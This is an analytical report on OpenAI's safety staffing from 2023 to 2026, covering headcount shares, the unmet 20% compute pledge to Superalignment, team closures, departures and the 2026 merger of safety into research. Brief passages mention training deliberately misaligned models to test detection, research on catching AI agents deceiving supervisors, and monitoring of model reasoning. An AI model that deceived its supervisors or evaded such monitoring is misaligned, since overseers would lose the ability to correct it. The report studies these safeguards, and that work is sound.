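The faster a company grows, the more safety staff it must hire to keep their share of its workforce constant. During 2023, OpenAI could have kept safety at 5% by adding about two safety staff a month. Under its hiring plan for the rest of 2026, it would have needed to add about 19 a month, equal to 5% of its entire staff in February 2023. Safety staff would then have to number 400 by the end of 2026 to make up 5% of the company. That is more than Olson's rough estimate of 373 safety staff at four labs combined, although her count may cover a different set of jobs.

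Recruiting at that rate might be impossible for core safety work, since few people have the training. It is more realistic for broad safety work, because software engineers and fraud investigators can move into it from other industries. A company that tried to keep its broad share constant would therefore probably end up with a larger proportion of safeguards and enforcement staff.

Fortune reported in August 2024 that more than half of the OpenAI employees working on AGI safety had left within a few months, so some of the company's safety hiring after that only replaced people who had left.

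### The count of 200

The figure of about 200 comes from Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He gave it on 12 May 2026 as a defence witness in the Musk trial, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He was under oath and knows the company's safety work well, but he was answering the charge that OpenAI had put profit ahead of safety, so he had a strong reason to count generously.

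His number is a broad one. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a copy of The Verge's live coverage, lists the teams he described:

- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- preparedness, which handles OpenAI's framework for severe risks
- alignment, which helps train models to act in line with human values
- model policy, which writes the public description of how models should behave
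- other teams that carry out investigations

Alignment and much of preparedness would count as core safety work. Model policy and investigations would count as broad safety work, and safety systems probably includes both kinds. Neither account gives a figure for any single team, so the core share is unknown. If half of the 200 did core work, the core share would be 2.2%.

By the broad count, safety staff made up about 4.4% of the 4,500 employees reported in March. If OpenAI had been hiring at the planned rate, it had around 5,100 employees when Kolter spoke seven weeks later, and the safety share was 3.9%. If the company grew to 8,000 employees without adding safety staff, the share would fall to 2.5%. To keep the share at 4.4% at that size, it would have to hire 156 more safety staff, nearly as many as it hired in its first ten years.

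Safety's share of staff fell after ChatGPT if OpenAI had at least 17 broad safety staff in February 2023, because 17 out of 375 is 4.5%. That threshold is low, and the company already had alignment researchers, policy researchers and people enforcing the rules on how customers used its models, so a fall seems more likely than not. This inference depends on applying Kolter's generous definition to 2023 as well. Comparing only the alignment researchers of 2023 with his 200 could easily make safety's share appear to have risen.

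By the same numbers, safety staff accounted for at most 4.8% of OpenAI's headcount growth between February 2023 and March 2026. The company gained about 4,125 employees in that period, and the 4.8% figure assumes that it started with no safety staff and added all 200 by the end.

### Should sales staff count?

One objection is that a salesperson in Singapore takes nothing away from an alignment researcher in San Francisco. Sales may even help, since revenue pays for research. According to the UK accounts, staff there cost £2.3 million each in 2025, mostly in salaries and share awards. The 2017 funding survey had assumed about $300,000 a year for a safety researcher in industry, including computing. A company that couldn't sell its products would struggle to employ 200 safety staff at the 2025 cost.

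Excluding sales staff weakens the case that safety's share of OpenAI's staff fell, but doesn't overturn it. Sales and related roles were 28% of OpenAI's openings in March 2026. If they were also 28% of its employees, 3,240 people worked outside sales. That percentage is probably too high for employees, because sales roles had been only 18% of openings a year before. If nobody worked in sales in February 2023, the rest of the company grew 8.6-fold. Both assumptions favour OpenAI. Under them, safety's share of non-sales staff fell if the company had more than about 23 safety staff in early 2023, compared with a threshold of 17 when sales staff are included. Using the newsletter's 40% instead of 28% raises the non-sales threshold to about 28.

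So most of the dilution came from other kinds of hiring, presumably including the engineers, product managers and data-centre specialists OpenAI needed to build and run its services. Their work is more likely to create a need for safety staff, because a new product gives people new ways to misuse a model and has to be tested and monitored. But automated filters can handle more customers without more staff, so safety teams don't necessarily have to grow as fast as the rest of the company.

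No reliable headcount of research staff alone exists for comparison. SQ Magazine says that about 32% of employees worked in "research or technical development" in 2025, but its total headcount for that year was almost certainly wrong, so the percentage is useful only as an illustration. If it held for 4,500 employees, there would be 1,440 researchers, and Kolter's 200 would equal 14% of them. Even 14% overstates safety's share, because some of the 200 are investigators or policy staff who wouldn't belong in a count of researchers.

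If half of OpenAI's 375 employees were researchers in February 2023, the research staff grew nearly eightfold by 2026. Safety's share of that staff fell if OpenAI started with more than about 26 safety staff. This threshold is higher than 17, and one could reasonably doubt whether OpenAI exceeded it.

The choice of denominator matters more for the hiring planned for 2026. Research was 7% of OpenAI's openings, and 7% of the 3,500 planned hires is 245 people. Starting from the illustrative figure of 1,440, research staff would grow by 17%, while the whole company would grow by 78%. OpenAI would then need 34 more safety staff to keep safety's share of research steady, but 156 to keep its share of the whole company steady. If OpenAI had half as many researchers to start with, the 34 would become 68. The estimate of 245 research hires is probably somewhat low, because one listing can lead to several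 hires, and so are the 34 and 68 based on it, but a fairly large error would still leave both below 156.

The number of researchers is also becoming a poorer guide to how much research a company does. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers run several coding agents at once, and their use of agents is growing faster than that of other teams. The company expects agents to do safety research too. A safety team of 200 with plenty of agents might get more done than a larger team with few. As agents do more of the work, the division of computing power between safety and other research may matter more than the division of staff.

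## The promise of 20% of compute to safety at OpenAI

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Four people who worked on the effort, or closely with it, later said that its main team got 1% to 2% of the company's compute. Outsiders can't check the share delivered, because neither the amount of compute OpenAI's safety researchers used nor the company's total at the time is public.

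### The Superalignment team

In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, would lead a new Superalignment team with Jan Leike, who had joined from DeepMind in 2021. The first members came from OpenAI's previous alignment team and elsewhere in the company.

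People can't reliably judge work they don't understand, which limits reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI therefore planned to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human, check that it was trustworthy, and run it at huge scale to work on aligning AI smarter than people. The team would also use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems and to automate the search for bad behaviour. It would train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its tests detected them.

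Leike gave the team's size in an interview that month, Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). It had about 20 people, might have 30 by the end of the year, and would probably not pass 100 within the four years. OpenAI had roughly 600 employees in July, if it grew steadily between the known totals, so the team was about 3.3% of them. About 25 people remained when OpenAI closed the team in May 2024. On the same assumption the company then had around 1,300 employees, which puts the team at about 2%. This was dilution over just ten months: the team grew by a quarter while the company doubled. (Other OpenAI staff also did core safety work, so neither percentage is the company's full core share.)

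Leike expected the effort to grow by running the equivalent of millions of virtual researchers rather than by relying on a large staff, and this would take a great deal of compute. Other parts of the plan, such as automated tools that study every part of a large model, could also use compute. He told Filan that OpenAI chose 20% because it was large enough to show the company was serious. If the share had been much larger, people might have doubted that OpenAI could keep the promise and still train leading models.

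### A fixed amount of compute

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" make this a fixed amount, so safety's share of compute can shrink as the company grows, just as its share of staff can. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the pledge was 20 units. Once the company holds 500 units, those 20 are only 4%, and OpenAI would have to give safety another 80 to bring its share back to 20%.

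Leike told Filan, and Rob Wiblin in another interview that summer, that "secured" compute meant everything OpenAI had access to plus everything it had ordered. Suppose that 40 of the 100 units were running and 60 were on order. If OpenAI had handed over the promised 20 units at once, they would have been half of the compute then running.

Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep to roughly 20% as it bought more compute. Leike said it depended on how things went, and that the team might need much less than the pledge or a lot more. He was optimistic that OpenAI would provide more if the team had a good way to use it, but this was his expectation, not a company commitment.

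One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than in alignment. Leike replied that the right comparison was with other spending on alignment, and that the pledge was far more than a threefold increase on what OpenAI had been investing. The promised increase may well have been that large, but that doesn't show whether safety's share of OpenAI's investment was growing or shrinking.

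Many people repeated the pledge without saying that it covered only compute secured to date. The South China Morning Post dropped "to date" and described 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it includes future purchases. Wiblin told listeners at the start of his interview that OpenAI was committing 20% of its computational resources. Altman also left out the limit later.

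### What the team received

The first detailed account of whether OpenAI kept its promise appeared in Fortune in May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six anonymous people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who all said the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a budget it reviewed each quarter, and Superalignment's allocation was far below 20%. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

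The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the compute shortage held back more ambitious work. Five sources said the shortage worsened after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, which Sutskever had voted for. Sutskever did not return to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. Either way, if the team's compute depended on who could argue for it, the pledge seems not to have been protected in the budget.

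Kahn did not say what percentage the team received. In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, gave a figure. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. Tech Brew's summary of the article presents the old hardware as part of the overall finding, although the claim came from that one researcher. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

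Team members are well placed to know what they asked for and what they got. They are less likely to know the company's total compute, which the 1% to 2% figure depends on, or how much compute other teams spent on related work. The two articles may have fewer than ten separate sources between them, since some people may have spoken to both reporters. Some sources probably had grievances, but Kahn's also took a risk by talking to him, since they said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Leike made part of the complaint publicly when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

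OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It disputed the New Yorker's report that researchers believed the company was keeping its better hardware for profit-making work. Its denial did not cover the 1% to 2% figure.

If the figure is right, the team had little compute even for its size. The team made up between 2% and 3.3% of OpenAI's staff, so each member had at most about as much compute as the average employee, and perhaps a third as much. That average includes salespeople and lawyers, who need hardly any compute. The full 20% would have given each member about six times the average in July 2023.

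### Four readings of the pledge

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The source thought it could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and most of it in the last. Another reading, the popular one, is that OpenAI promised 20% of all its compute, including whatever it bought later.

The table applies these readings to a hypothetical company that has secured 100 units of compute by the start and holds 100, 200, 350 and 500 units in successive years. A unit is a fixed amount of compute per year.

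| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute in year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of the original compute, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4% |
| 5% of the original compute, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1% |
| 2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 2.8% |
| 20% of all compute, including later purchases | 20 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 20% |

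The most generous reading promises more than ten times as much as the least generous (230 units over four years, against 20).

The popular reading contradicts both OpenAI's wording and Leike's explanation of it. The reports also count against that reading, and against a reading of 20% of the original compute every year, because the team's allocation never came near that level in its ten months. OpenAI could have met either standard only if other teams were doing nearly all the work on superintelligence alignment, which is hard to believe because OpenAI had called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet".

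At 5% a year, the gap is smaller. Kahn's finding doesn't rule this reading out, since 5% is also nowhere close to 20%, but the New Yorker's figure probably does. Five units would be 2% of the company's compute only if the total had reached 250 units before the team closed, and 1% only if it had reached 500. OpenAI was buying quickly, but those totals are two and a half and five times the 2023 base, which already included outstanding orders.

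The remaining reading is that the promise was back-loaded, which fits the reported 1% to 2% almost exactly. On this reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver the compute, and most of it should be going to alignment now, in the fourth year. No public data show whether this is happening. Murati's reported remark makes it unlikely that OpenAI deliberately planned to back-load the compute, since she could have told Leike that it was coming later.

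Because the amount of compute OpenAI pledged was fixed, delivering it late would also cost the company relatively little. The New Yorker estimated that the pledged compute was potentially worth more than $1 billion. Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote to OpenAI that it had committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. One billion dollars is 0.6% of that annual average. Spending will probably be well below the average in the early years, but even if OpenAI spent only $50 billion in a year, the entire pledge would cost 2% of that, or less if chips have become cheaper. OpenAI could therefore deliver everything it promised in 2023 while giving safety a very small share of its compute.

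### Which work counts towards the 20%

In July 2024 five senators asked Altman, in a US Senate letter (2024), whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was giving. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, NDTV (2024) reported. He gave no figure for what safety research had received so far. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company.

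A low allocation to the Superalignment team doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the alignment problem, not necessarily for his own group. If his researchers developed a promising method, a team better at large-scale engineering might spend much of the compute on it.

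OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. Kwon and Altman were now counting safety efforts of every kind toward the pledge, a reclassification that makes it much easier to meet.

Leike told Filan in an interview that his old alignment team had worked partly on OpenAI's current models. After ChatGPT's success, that work moved to other teams and became a project involving probably more than 100 people, perhaps hundreds. Even 100 would have been about 17% of OpenAI's staff in July 2023, five times the share in Superalignment. Much of the project's work was improving a product. If OpenAI counted all the compute the project used as safety compute, it might have reached 20% without giving Leike's team any more chips.

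### Later commitments

No other developer seems to have promised a set percentage of its compute to safety since OpenAI's promise, although a less publicised pledge could exist. The closest later figure is also from OpenAI, and is also about 20%. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

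A 20% monitoring overhead is less than 20% of total compute. If a company uses 100 units of compute and monitors all of it, monitoring adds 20 units, or 17% of the new total of 120. If it monitors only half, monitoring adds 10 units, or 9% of 110. OpenAI applies the system only to its riskiest work, so monitoring's share must be lower than 17%, but the exact figure depends on how much work the system covers.

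The money also serves a different purpose from the one OpenAI promised in 2023. It pays for monitoring, a safeguard on OpenAI's current models, whereas the Superalignment team was doing research on models that didn't exist yet. Monitoring would presumably count under Altman's company-wide version of the pledge. Unlike a fixed amount of compute, spending on monitoring has the advantage of rising with the work it covers. But OpenAI reported the 20% as a cost and did not promise to keep spending it, so the share would fall if the company found a cheaper way to monitor its models.

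## Departures and closed teams at OpenAI, 2024 to early 2026

Between May 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that the press described as safety teams: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Many of its best-known safety researchers left in the same period. One former employee estimated that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of future AI had left by August 2024.

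Staff departures, team closures and the end of research are different events, although news reports often treat them as one. OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team and reassigned all its members. Lilian Weng, who led the safety systems team, left in November 2024, but her team continued under a new head. Research can also stop while the researchers stay, if their new managers assign them other work.

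### Superalignment, May 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and the company closed the team of about 25 people within days. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping it separate, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024).

Leike said publicly that he left because he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time and wanted much more of its effort to go into security, monitoring, preparedness and safety. Altman replied that he was sad to see Leike go and that OpenAI had more to do.

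Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had also spread their safety and responsibility staff around the company. The companies argued that safety work should happen everywhere, not in a separate team. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment's history only partly supports the critics, since it was a dedicated team with a public promise of compute and still reportedly got very little. But its members could at least point to that promise, while researchers spread across other teams have no budget of their own to defend.

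Some of the team's members continued similar projects elsewhere in OpenAI, as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, acknowledged a few months later. Zico Kolter, the board member who testified in the Musk trial, also said that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had done, The Verge Today reported. As a witness for OpenAI, he had a strong reason to say that all of it continued, so "some" probably means that part of it had stopped.

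### AGI Readiness, October 2024

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world could cope with much more powerful AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after six years and that OpenAI would distribute his staff among other teams. The teams he had led started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. They also worked on the first system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. Most of this was policy work, so the closure affected the broad safety count much more than the core count.

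In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave much milder reasons than Leike. He said he lacked time for research he thought important, found the limits on what he could publish too tight, and wanted to be independent of the industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, but he thought OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree. He also encouraged people to work there, especially on safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company fully supported his decision, according to CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*.

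Brundage said that a group of economists, until recently part of his team, would move under OpenAI's new chief economist, and that some projects would pass to the Mission Alignment team. Economists who study AI's effects on jobs would not normally count as safety staff, so their move shouldn't affect the safety share under either definition.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified in the same trial that members could look for other jobs inside OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, and left. About half the team also chose to leave, according to a press report of her testimony reposted by SarkariForms.

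Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who reported to Brundage, resigned that November. He told colleagues that the events of the past year had made it harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long run. He also said he had other reasons for leaving and had enjoyed his time there, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*.

OpenAI has not published the team's size. If it had ten members and five left, the loss would have been about 0.3% of the company's 1,700 employees. News reports from the week of the closure accurately described OpenAI's plan to reassign the team, but they were a poor indication of how many people would accept.

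### Mission Alignment, early 2026

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, a month before AGI Readiness closed. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment early in 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Data Phoenix says the team had six or seven people and describes Achiam's new job as studying how AI will change the world.

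It is doubtful whether OpenAI's mission alignment team was a safety team. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) notes that OpenAI had once described the team's purpose as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world* reports that when OpenAI closed the team, a spokesperson called it a support unit that explained the company's mission to employees and the public. The later description fits better with other reports about the team, which had no known programme of technical alignment research, although OpenAI had an incentive to make a team it was closing sound unimportant.

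The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but the only projects known to have moved there came from AGI Readiness. OpenAI closed AGI Readiness and then Mission Alignment within about 16 months, and no public account shows what happened to those projects after the second closure.

Mission Alignment probably had no core safety staff, so closing the team would have left the core count unchanged. Even if all seven members had counted as broad safety staff and moved to unrelated work, the safety share of the company's roughly 4,500 employees would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

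### Kokotajlo's estimate

The only public estimate of how many long-term safety staff OpenAI lost comes from Kokotajlo, who worked there on AI governance from 2022 until he quit in April 2024. He told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on issues related to AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by late August, a loss of about 14 people, or 47%. Some later articles said that more than half had left, slightly more than his numbers support.

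Kokotajlo did not publish a list, and he had been gone from OpenAI for four months, though he still had friends there working on AGI safety. Names reported in the press provide a rough check. Goldman named ten people who had left, and Kokotajlo makes 11. Transformer named six more in November, bringing the total to 17. Some of them may have left after August, and at least one, Cullen O'Keefe, worked on policy and law, so he might not have been among the 30. An estimate of 14 therefore looks reasonable, and perhaps a little low.

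His estimate also implies that at least about nine of Superalignment's 25 members had left within roughly three months of the team's closure, even if all 16 of the remaining people had come from that team.

Kokotajlo's figures leave out everybody working on the safety of OpenAI's existing models, who far outnumbered his 30. They probably also leave out anyone hired to do AGI safety work during 2024, because he seems to have been counting how many of the original group remained. His estimate is therefore good evidence of attrition, but weaker evidence of how many people worked on AGI safety in August.

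OpenAI did not at first respond to Goldman. A day later a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. The spokesperson did not dispute the estimate or offer another.

Staff turnover is high throughout the AI industry, so some of these people would have left anyway. By late September 2024, outsiders had confirmed the departures of 56 of the 770 people OpenAI employed the previous November (about 7%). They certainly missed some, but even if the true number was three times as high, the company as a whole would have lost 22% of its staff, compared with 47% of Kokotajlo's group.

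How much the departures mattered is also disputed. Goldman reported that several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, considered the fear of AI as a threat to humanity overhyped. On their view, OpenAI lost people working on a distant or imaginary problem. But some of the best methods for controlling present models, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, came from people who were worried about future ones.

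### How much was attrition and how much dilution

The table compares Kokotajlo's two figures with OpenAI's total staff, which was 770 in November 2023 and about 1,700 in October 2024. It shows the actual change and what would have happened if only one of the two had changed.

| | AGI safety staff | All staff | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the departures | 30 | 770 | 3.9% |
| Attrition only | 16 | 770 | 2.1% |
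| Dilution only | 30 | 1,700 | 1.8% |
| Both | 16 | 1,700 | 0.9% |

Even if all 30 had stayed, the company's growth would have cut the share by 55%. Without that growth, the departures would have cut it by 47%. Together they cut it by about three quarters.

To keep AGI safety staff at 3.9% of its 1,700 employees, OpenAI would have needed 66 people, 50 more than the 16 who remained. Fourteen of those 50 would have replaced people who left, and the other 36 would have been needed to keep up with the company's growth.

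These percentages are rougher than they look, partly because Kokotajlo described losses during 2024, between the dates of the two staff totals. If OpenAI grew steadily, it had about 900 employees in January and 1,550 in late August, and safety's share of staff fell from 3.3% to 1.0%. Dilution alone would have cut the share by 42%, slightly less than attrition alone. Dilution and attrition were probably about equally important, but the evidence is too weak to rank them.

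Uncounted hires could also change the result. If OpenAI had recruited ten AGI safety researchers whom Kokotajlo missed, it would have had 26 in August, or 1.7% of staff, which is still only half the January share. To keep the share from falling, it would have needed to hire about 36 in eight months, more people than were in the original group, and hiring on that scale would have been hard to miss in such a small field.

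None of this gives OpenAI's full safety share, because the calculation covers only people working on the risks of future AI.

### Did OpenAI replace them?

OpenAI has not said how many people it hired into safety systems, preparedness or alignment in 2024 and 2025, but two headcounts give some idea. When Weng left in November 2024, her safety systems team had more than 80 members, according to News Minimalist's *OpenAI safety researcher Lilian Weng announces departure after seven years*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Kolter's count of safety staff across the whole company was 200 in May 2026.

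In broad terms, OpenAI more than made up for the departures. If nobody was in both groups, Kokotajlo's 16 and the 80 add up to 96 safety staff in late 2024. Kolter's figure is about twice that.

The share of staff working on safety, broadly defined, still seems to have fallen. The 96 people counted in 2024 were 5.6% of about 1,700 employees, while Kolter's figure of 200 was about 4.4% of 4,500. If everyone in Kokotajlo's group had already moved into safety systems, the 2024 share was about 4.7% and the fall was slight. But Kolter also included teams such as preparedness and model policy, and the 2024 count leaves out most of their staff. Including them would raise the 2024 share and make the fall larger.

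Between the two counts, OpenAI added about 104 safety staff and about 2,800 employees in total, so safety made up at most about 3.7% of its net growth. This growth came after the best-known departures, when one might expect a company under criticism to rebuild its safety teams quickly.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI rebuilt its long-term research. It could easily have returned to the old number of 30 people working on AGI safety, since they would be only 15% of the 200 people Kolter counted. It is very unlikely to have returned to the old share of 3.9%. With 4,500 employees, that would be 175 people, or nearly nine in ten of Kolter's total, which also includes policy writers and investigators.

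OpenAI could fairly object that some safety work once aimed at future systems now applies to current ones. In 2023, research on how to catch an AI agent deceiving its supervisors addressed a future problem. By 2026, OpenAI had AI agents working inside the company and staff who monitored them. Some people whom Kokotajlo would have excluded in 2024, because they worked on current models, may now be doing much of what Superalignment planned to do. This makes the comparison less certain, but restoring the old share would take well over 100 such people.

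### Seniority

The most senior people were the hardest to replace. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist. John Schulman, another co-founder, took charge of alignment after Leike left, but he had also left by August 2024. Weng, who left three months later, had been at OpenAI for seven years and was vice president of research and safety. AI News reported that a spokesperson was confident her team would continue to play a key role. Johannes Heidecke, who succeeded her as head of safety systems, had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst. He knew the work but had much less standing in the company than a founder.

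OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks. In July 2024 the company moved the team's founder, Aleksander Mądry, to research on reasoning. OpenAI described this as a bigger role in research, but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new role seemed much less prominent than his old one. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still work on core AI safety. If so, the safety headcount did not change, although the team lost its most senior advocate. His replacement left the role in spring 2025, and OpenAI spread the work across several teams. It recruited a new head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026, according to the news summary site Tokenfeed.

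Leaders of more specialised teams also left. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, departed about a year after Brundage, according to Gizmodo.

By early 2026, nobody who had led Superalignment, AGI Readiness, safety systems or preparedness at the start of 2024 still held that job. OpenAI had found capable successors for several of them, but a co-founder or chief scientist no longer ran any safety team. The loss of such senior leaders probably reduced the teams' resources as well as their prestige, as reportedly happened when Sutskever left Superalignment.

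The newer leaders did not stay long either. Heidecke and Achiam had left by August 2026, as had Sandhini Agarwal, who had also led safety teams (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). In October, three fired OpenAI employees said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

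## Merging safety into research: OpenAI's reorganisation of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, and its head of safety left. The company announced no cuts to safety staff, so their share of the workforce probably did not change that month. But the reorganisation made safety staff harder to count, and may have made it harder for them to object to a launch.

A *merger into research* moves safety staff under the managers who develop models, without cutting any jobs. OpenAI's reorganisation only partly fits this description. The safety teams began reporting to a research executive, but at least some kept their names and their own leaders.

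### The new reporting line

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, described a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to a newsletter commentary, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, so Jain has two research executives above her.

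Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff in the same week that he was leaving. Zeff reported that Heidecke's departure followed the reorganisation, but did not report that the reorganisation caused it.

Lilian Weng was OpenAI's vice president of research and safety in 2024, so the arrangement was not entirely new, although The Next Web called Glaese's role newly created. Glaese also came from the safety side, since alignment is core safety work. OpenAI has not disclosed how many people who develop new capabilities report to her, so it is unclear whether the company fully merged safety into research or mainly joined two groups of safety staff under one manager.

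### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Existing groups had taken over its work, with different teams covering cybersecurity and biological risks, according to a summary in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

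OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson said that the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The statement did not call her interim. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. Engadget apologised for its original story. The Next Web added the denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. It left the rest of the article unchanged and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

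The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including that the work continues and that specialists divide it by subject. TNW also wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Scandinaro stayed to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, which would still count as safety work. So neither account implies a smaller safety staff, although Engadget's original text referred to "staff cuts".

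They disagree about whether the specialists still form a team. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a single head of preparedness can compare risks across subjects, and regulators know whom to ask if an assessment turns out to be wrong. OpenAI says that person is now Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems. Most likely, OpenAI kept the specialists but gave up having a separate head for them.

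TNW went further than the evidence when it wrote that senior people in the teams shipping the product now make decisions about critical risks. Summaries of the Financial Times article mention only existing teams, and OpenAI says the specialists report to the head of safety.

### The case for merging

Mark Chen argued that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. His argument depends on two assumptions, that problems are easier to fix during development than just before launch, and that safety staff get involved earlier when they share a manager with the people building the model.

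There is good evidence that involving safety staff early helps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published ten days after the news of the merger, describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When a limited group of employees used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from the failures. It then improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Safety staff who saw the model only at a final check would have relied on the tests that missed these problems.

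It is less clear that safety staff need to share a manager with model developers. Much of this episode presumably took place before the July merger, so OpenAI caught the failures under its old structure. A company can also give a separate safety team early access by requiring every training project to include a member of that team.

TNW gave another argument for spreading the work, saying that a central risk team's warnings can be filed and then ignored because the people writing the assessments are not the people closest to the models. It added that many security organisations had moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason, but it named none.

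In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. This happened after the reorganisation, so it counts against the idea that the merger left nobody able to stop a model. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so the decision may have had little to do with the new structure.

### The case against merging

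Critics quoted in general terms by The Next Web argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. Safety staff who need to oppose a launch may be less willing to do so, or less likely to succeed, if their boss is also responsible for finishing models. That boss can also move people and computing power from safety to other research without anyone outside the department noticing.

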